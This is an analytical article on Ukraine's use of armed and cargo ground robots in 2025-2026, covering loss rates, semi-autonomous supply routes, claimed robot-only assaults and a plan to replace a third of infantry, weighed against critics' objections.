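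Near Kupiansk, in the Kharkiv region, FPV drones and mines have cut the number of missions a robot lasts from 12 to 15 down to three or four. *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots “Persian elephants”* (Mukhina, 2026) reported this in August, citing a Khartiia commander. The change would raise the number of robots used up in 10,000 missions from about 670 to 830 to between 2,500 and 3,300.

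This is one commander's figure for one stretch of the front, and the national numbers suggest that it is not typical. If robots everywhere had lasted three or four missions, the 31,398 missions in October would have destroyed roughly 7,800 to 10,500 of them. The ministry's plan for the first half of the year works out at about 4,200 new robots a month. Units could not have kept increasing their missions for long at that rate of loss unless they were buying that many more themselves.

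Still, Kupiansk may show what happens once Russian drone pilots start hunting robots in earnest. A $20,000 robot costs about $1,300 to $1,700 a mission if it lasts 12 to 15 missions, but $5,000 to $6,700 if it lasts three or four. Even the higher cost is small compared with a life, but a brigade that runs out of robots has to send people again.

The commander called today's robots "Persian elephants" and said the army needed "Arabian steeds", which presumably means something faster and more nimble. The National Guard's new model, however, is the size of a car. It needs fewer trips to move the same load, but it is a bigger target and a greater loss if destroyed.

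Robots also need people to operate and repair them. In early 2025 Yabchanka counted at least four people for an armed robot, including the crew of the flying drone that relayed its signal and watched the ground. A cargo robot doesn't need a gunner, but it often needs the same relay. Workshops of ten to twelve people in a brigade's drone battalion replace motors, wheels and radios, often before a new robot's first mission. The army has to find all these people, and good electronics technicians are scarce.

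### Self-driving on supply routes

One way to need fewer operators is to let the robot drive. In October 2026 Khartiia's Lava Regiment sent a robot on a 20 km supply route in the Kharkiv sector, and software drove 93% of the way. The operator took over for 1.4 km. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026) described how it worked:

1. Before the mission, a scanning system travels along the route and measures the terrain with laser pulses.
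2. Software turns the measurements into a 3D model.
3. On the run itself, the robot's cameras pick out the road, its edges and any obstacles, and the software decides how to steer.
4. The operator can change the route, set the speed for each section and take control.

The robot no longer needs an unbroken video link, so a lost signal is less likely to strand it. In late November, Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, reported on a run of almost 20 km with no one steering, probably the run described earlier. The crew watched for mines and Russian drones instead.

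The method's weakness is that something has to travel the route first. After the scan, a shell can crater the road or a Russian drone can drop a mine on it. The cameras may spot the crater, but a small mine in the grass is harder to see, which is a good reason to keep people watching.

Andrii Kopach, who commands the regiment's ground-robot battalion, said the system turns the operator from a driver into a dispatcher, and that the aim is for one person to supervise several robots. His call sign is Matematyk, so he is almost certainly the "Mathematician" who described stalled evacuations and scattered mines in early 2025. For now, each dispatcher supervises one robot, so the system reduces operators' work but not the number of operators needed.

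Tencore has made the bolder claim that its software drove robots of the Achilles Brigade along a front-line route for 17 hours, and that this was the first operation of its kind in the world. Katola (2026), in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, noted that three weeks earlier the company had called its first combat mission only "maybe" the world's first, and had not named the unit.

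These few runs took place in a month with more than 30,000 missions. Kopach's regiment next wants to try its system on evacuations, where a wrong turn would matter much more.

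## Can ground robots attack and hold positions without infantry?

To replace infantry, robots would have to take and hold ground, which is much harder than carrying supplies. Ukrainian units have publicised three cases in which they say robots took or held ground without infantry. Two come from the Third Army Corps, whose commander promised in 2026 to replace a third of his soldiers with robots, so the corps has a reason to present its cases favourably.

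### The attack near Lyptsi

On 20 December 2024 Volodymyr Dehtiarov, a spokesman for the Khartiia Brigade, said on national television that the brigade had attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with ground robots and FPV drones instead of infantry. According to the Kyiv Independent, he did not say when the attack took place. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment* (2024) includes the claim, qualified with "reportedly".

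The Kyiv Independent's *Inside Ukraine's historic first all-drone assault on Russian positions* (2025) gives a fuller account, drawing on interviews with the brigade's officers. The brigade's commander gave his drone units a week to organise the attack. They rehearsed it three times and moved the machines to their starting points two days ahead. The officer known as Mathematician had expected the attack to fail. It took an hour or two. Each machine had its own pilot, and the pilots sat in different places and followed the fight on a shared video feed. One robot got stuck in mud, and the unit recovered it later.

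By his count, fewer than 100 soldiers took part, including planners and support staff, and they launched about 30 drones. At roughly three people per drone, the attack probably didn't save much manpower, but it kept all of those people off the open ground in front of the Russian position. Infantry moved in as soon as the robots had finished, and Ukrainian troops still held the position the following February.

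The outside evidence is limited. According to 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots*, Wall Street Journal reporters watched footage supplied by Ukraine of Russian FPV drones diving at the robots and one robot firing back at the Russian line. A spokesperson told the Journal that the soldiers who went in afterwards found Russian bodies. The US Army took the attack seriously enough to assess it in June 2025, and Bidochko (2026) says in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* that the assessment recommended pairing ground robots with aerial drones. The attack almost certainly happened, but the details still depend on the brigade's account.

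### Two prisoners in the Kharkiv region

The 3rd Assault Brigade, part of the Third Army Corps, announced in the summer of 2025 that its robots had captured a position and prisoners in the Kharkiv region. "No infantry, no casualties," it wrote on Telegram, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrainian forces use ground robots to seize enemy position, capture Russian soldiers*.

A video of one attack, described in a New York Times article that the Deccan Herald reprinted, shows several small robots loaded with explosives driving through a grassy valley towards a Russian trench. A flying drone drops a bomb to clear the way, and one robot rushes in and explodes while the others hold back. A cardboard sign with a request to surrender then appears above the trench, and two Russian soldiers climb out and walk to the Ukrainian lines.

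"Makar", who commands NC13, the brigade's company of armed robots, later gave details that are missing from the video. He told Liuksikov (2025), in *The Winner is Not the One Who Invented the Technology*, that the robots' task was to destroy the shelters ahead of an infantry attack. The Russians surrendered instead, and Ukrainian infantry, who must have been waiting close by, occupied the position within 15 minutes without firing a shot. "No infantry" therefore fairly describes the fight but not the whole operation.

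The brigade said this was the first time in history that soldiers had surrendered to ground robots. The Lowy Institute says the first were likely three Russians who surrendered near Lyman in January 2026.

In April 2026 Zelensky said that unmanned systems alone had taken an enemy position for the first time in the war, and that the occupiers had surrendered. He did not name the operation. 404 Media thought the Khartiia attack fitted his description, but the surrender suggests he meant the 3rd Assault Brigade's operation.

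### Forty-five days at a junction

In the third case, a defensive one, the corps says a single robot with a machine gun held a front-line position for 45 days, with servicing and fresh ammunition every 48 hours. "Only the UGV system was present at the position," said Mykola Zinkevych, an officer of the corps, in the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026), which cites Defense One, adds that the position was a contested road junction and that the Russians attacked it repeatedly. The Atlantic Council dates this to late 2025, but Small Wars Journal dates it to the summer of that year.

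People were heavily involved, though from a distance. An operator controlled the robot remotely, and drones watched the area continuously and passed on targets. The robot was serviced every 48 hours for 45 days, or about 22 times. If mechanics went forward to the robot, they crossed the kill zone each time. If the robot drove back to them, which fits Zinkevych's statement better, the junction was empty while it was away, and only the drones could have covered it.

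No one outside the corps appears to have confirmed the story, and the Atlantic Council's article calls it a claim. Neither account gives the size of the Russian attacks or the number of soldiers who would otherwise have been there. Even so, keeping an enemy from using a junction for six weeks is part of what infantry do.

### Larger attacks in 2026

By December 2025 Makar's company had attacked with as many as five robots at once, and he wanted to make such attacks routine in 2026. The corps had an opportunity to do this in Operation Vivaldi, a counteroffensive near Lyman that ran from March to October. The corps said it had regained 277 square kilometres. *Ukraine Counterattacked Under A Blanket Of Air Power* (Axe, 2026) puts the gain at about 34 square miles, or 88 square kilometres. *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that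 Reuters could not verify the battlefield accounts, although open-source analysts recorded changes in territory.

Robots carried supplies, machine guns and grenade launchers, and a bomber drone dropped one robot behind Russian positions. But Axe calls the Vivaldi operation a "classic combined arms op, with a robotic twist", because crewed aircraft had bombed targets behind the Russian front for months before the ground forces moved. Ryan (2026), in *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War*, is more enthusiastic and thinks robots are transforming land combat, but he also describes them working in teams with soldiers and conventional weapons.

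Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, reported in November that Russian drones had defeated an attack by robots alone that autumn. He thought the defeat wouldn't matter much, since Ukraine is producing tens of thousands of these robots and a later attack of the same size might succeed.

Fedorov apparently doesn't think the earlier captures settled the question either. After leaving the defence ministry, he launched an "Army of Robots" in September 2026, and one of its goals is to take a Russian position without infantry within a year, according to YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026).

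### The plan to replace a third of the infantry

Brigadier General Andrii Biletskyi, who commanded the Third Army Corps, has made the most ambitious promise. "We will replace a third of soldiers with robots," he said in a March 2026 interview quoted by Kohanets in *Ground Robots Could Replace One-Third of Troops*. He argues that constant drone surveillance has made it extremely hard to move or supply people at the front, and that robots can take over both logistics and combat roles. The Lowy Institute reports that he aims to cut the infantry that units need at the front by up to 30% by the end of 2026, and by up to 80% later.

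Other officials had set similar targets before him. Borniakov's trench concept of 2024 would have cut the 70 people to 30, or by 57%.

Zinkevych argues more simply that "robots do not bleed." By that reasoning, the army should use robots wherever a person would be at high risk, whether or not it ends up with fewer soldiers.

The corps repeated its 30% target all year, with small changes. In May, Biletskyi's adviser Vladyslav Sobolevskyi gave the deadline as the end of 2026, in Euromaidan Press' *From drones augmenting infantry to drones replacing it*. In June, the corps's deputy commander, Maksym Zhorin, gave it as autumn, according to 24 Kanal's *НРК до осени мають замінити 30% людей на фронті* (2026). In September, the corps still wanted to replace about a third of front-line troops by the end of the year, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Behind the killer robots of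 Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*.

No figure found by early December shows whether the corps is meeting the target. The closest is in the summary of a 24 Kanal interview from October, which says ground drones "replaced" 12,000 fighters during Vivaldi. That number probably doesn't mean 12,000 fewer soldiers. The Lowy Institute equates the 200 tonnes that one brigade's robots carried in a month with 10,000 soldiers carrying 20 kg each, but this counts each load as a separate soldier. If each soldier carried one load a night, about 330 soldiers could have moved the same weight in a month. The 12,000 may come from a similar calculation.

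In a statement Ukrinform reported on 29 November, Zhorin, by then deputy commander of a larger grouping of forces under Biletskyi, promised much less than he had in June. He said a robot could not replace a soldier as such but could take over certain functions, and that the army was still far from using robots to their full potential.

The target would be hard to check even with good data, because the corps is short of soldiers. Zhorin said in June that its brigades were not fully manned. Suppose a battalion has 300 infantry posts but only 210 infantrymen, and robots take over the work of the missing 90. That would be very useful, and the commander could truthfully say that robots had replaced 30% of his infantry, but he would have as many infantrymen as before.

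Biletskyi also told Reuters that infantry now performs just 10% of the tasks it did before the constant threat from the air. If that is even roughly right, it counts against using the number of tasks to estimate how many soldiers are needed, since Ukraine is still desperate for infantry. A soldier who watches a treeline all day performs few tasks but is still needed there.

### Objections and replies

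Many robots never reach the fight. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) lists terrain as the first problem, and the Lowy Institute cites a Ukrainian officer who said that in some conditions robots fail to arrive four times out of five. Advocates consider these losses acceptable. "It's better to lose four machines than one soldier," Yuliia Trybushna of the manufacturer NUMO Robotics told Kirichenko, who also wrote the Atlantic Council's article. If each robot has a one-in-five chance of arriving, a commander who sends five has about a 67% chance that at least one gets through. The true chance is probably lower, because the robots share a route and a Russian pilot who finds one is likely to find the rest. The advocates' argument holds as long as there are enough robots. Trybushna estimates that replacing most front-line positions would take 150,000 to 200,000 robots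 a year, but Ukraine planned to field just over 50,000 in 2026, most of them presumably for supply.

Clearing trenches and buildings is harder for robots, and Reuters and the Lowy Institute both say they can't do it as infantry can. Makar says "metal goes first," meaning that robots should destroy the shelters so that infantry arrives after the shooting. This is a good way to reduce the danger of assaults, but it still requires infantry to follow.

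The two sides differ most on whether robots can hold ground. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute, in RUSI's *Robots don't bleed*, expects that robots would struggle to hold territory and compares them to tanks without infantry support. Serafim Hordiienko, a soldier who has served as both a mortarman and a drone operator, argues in Euromaidan Press' *They find a sword, we find a shield* that drones watch and strike while only infantry can occupy space. The corps can answer with the 45 days at the junction, which Hordiienko's argument would rule out. But that was one robot at one position, with drones watching over it the whole time. The Atlantic Council raises the case of small Russian groups that slip past Ukrainian positions into a town, where soldiers have to find them and clear them out. A robot with a fixed post and a narrow view is badly suited to dealing with such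 groups.

Taking prisoners without infantry has worked surprisingly well. Russian soldiers have surrendered to flying drones often enough that Ukraine runs a programme in which a drone leads them out of the fighting. However, this works only if the prisoner cooperates. The two men in the 2025 video walked to the Ukrainian lines by themselves, and a robot carrying explosives could not have searched them or treated a wound.

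The link to the operator is another weakness. RAND notes that a fibre-optic cable, the usual remedy for jamming, limits the robot's range and can break. Bidochko adds that Russia has been jamming the satellite frequencies that Starlink terminals use since mid-2026. The advocates' long-term answer is autonomy, but that is a long way off in combat. The head of the manufacturer Ark Robotics estimates that at most 1% of the systems in use are truly autonomous. Driving a supply route that a scanner has already mapped is much easier to automate than an assault, where the enemy is trying to do something unexpected.

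RAND says remotely operated robots do not drastically reduce the number of people an army needs. Makar agrees that robots do not replace people, because people have to operate, maintain and improve them, but he says they could take over up to 80% of an infantryman's tasks. He sees the benefit as saving lives, because robots take infantrymen off the battlefield. RAND also sees this benefit, since an operator survives the loss of his robot. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, a former commander-in-chief, similarly says robots already allow the army to pull some people back and reduce casualties, but current technology can't replace humans at scale.

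### What this means for an unmanned war

None of these critics addressed Sukharevsky by name. RAND responded to the reported capture of a position, the Atlantic Council and the Lowy Institute assessed robots in general, and Euromaidan Press contrasted Hordiienko's remarks with Biletskyi's plan. Their arguments still apply to his forecast that unmanned systems will wage all future wars, but he never had the chance to answer them and might have agreed with several.

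If Sukharevsky's forecast means wars without infantry, the evidence so far is against it. In both successful attacks, infantry occupied the position afterwards, and the junction is the only known case of a robot holding ground for weeks. But he gave no date and was talking about later wars, so events in 2026 cannot refute him.

The failed attack by 28 robots closely resembled the war Sukharevsky described in April 2025, in which machines fight machines while people look on. Ukraine sent no soldiers, and Russia defended with drones. But the Russians still held the ground afterward, which his description doesn't account for.

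His narrower rule, that a robot should fight if it can, fits the evidence better. It is consistent with all three cases and with Makar's practice of sending robots ahead of the infantry. But robots can still do little of the fighting. Bidochko reports that combat makes up only 2% of ground-robot tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has a whole company for it. Sobolevskyi said 30% of the corps's drones take part in offensive actions, but he may have been counting flying drones too.

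The rule also doesn't settle whether a commander should send a robot that has a one-in-five chance of arriving. Sending it risks no one's life directly, which is a strong reason to try. But Small Wars Journal gives a price of $10,000 to $30,000 for the robot at the junction. At that price, 28 robots cost $280,000 to $840,000, money that could have bought machines to bring back the wounded.
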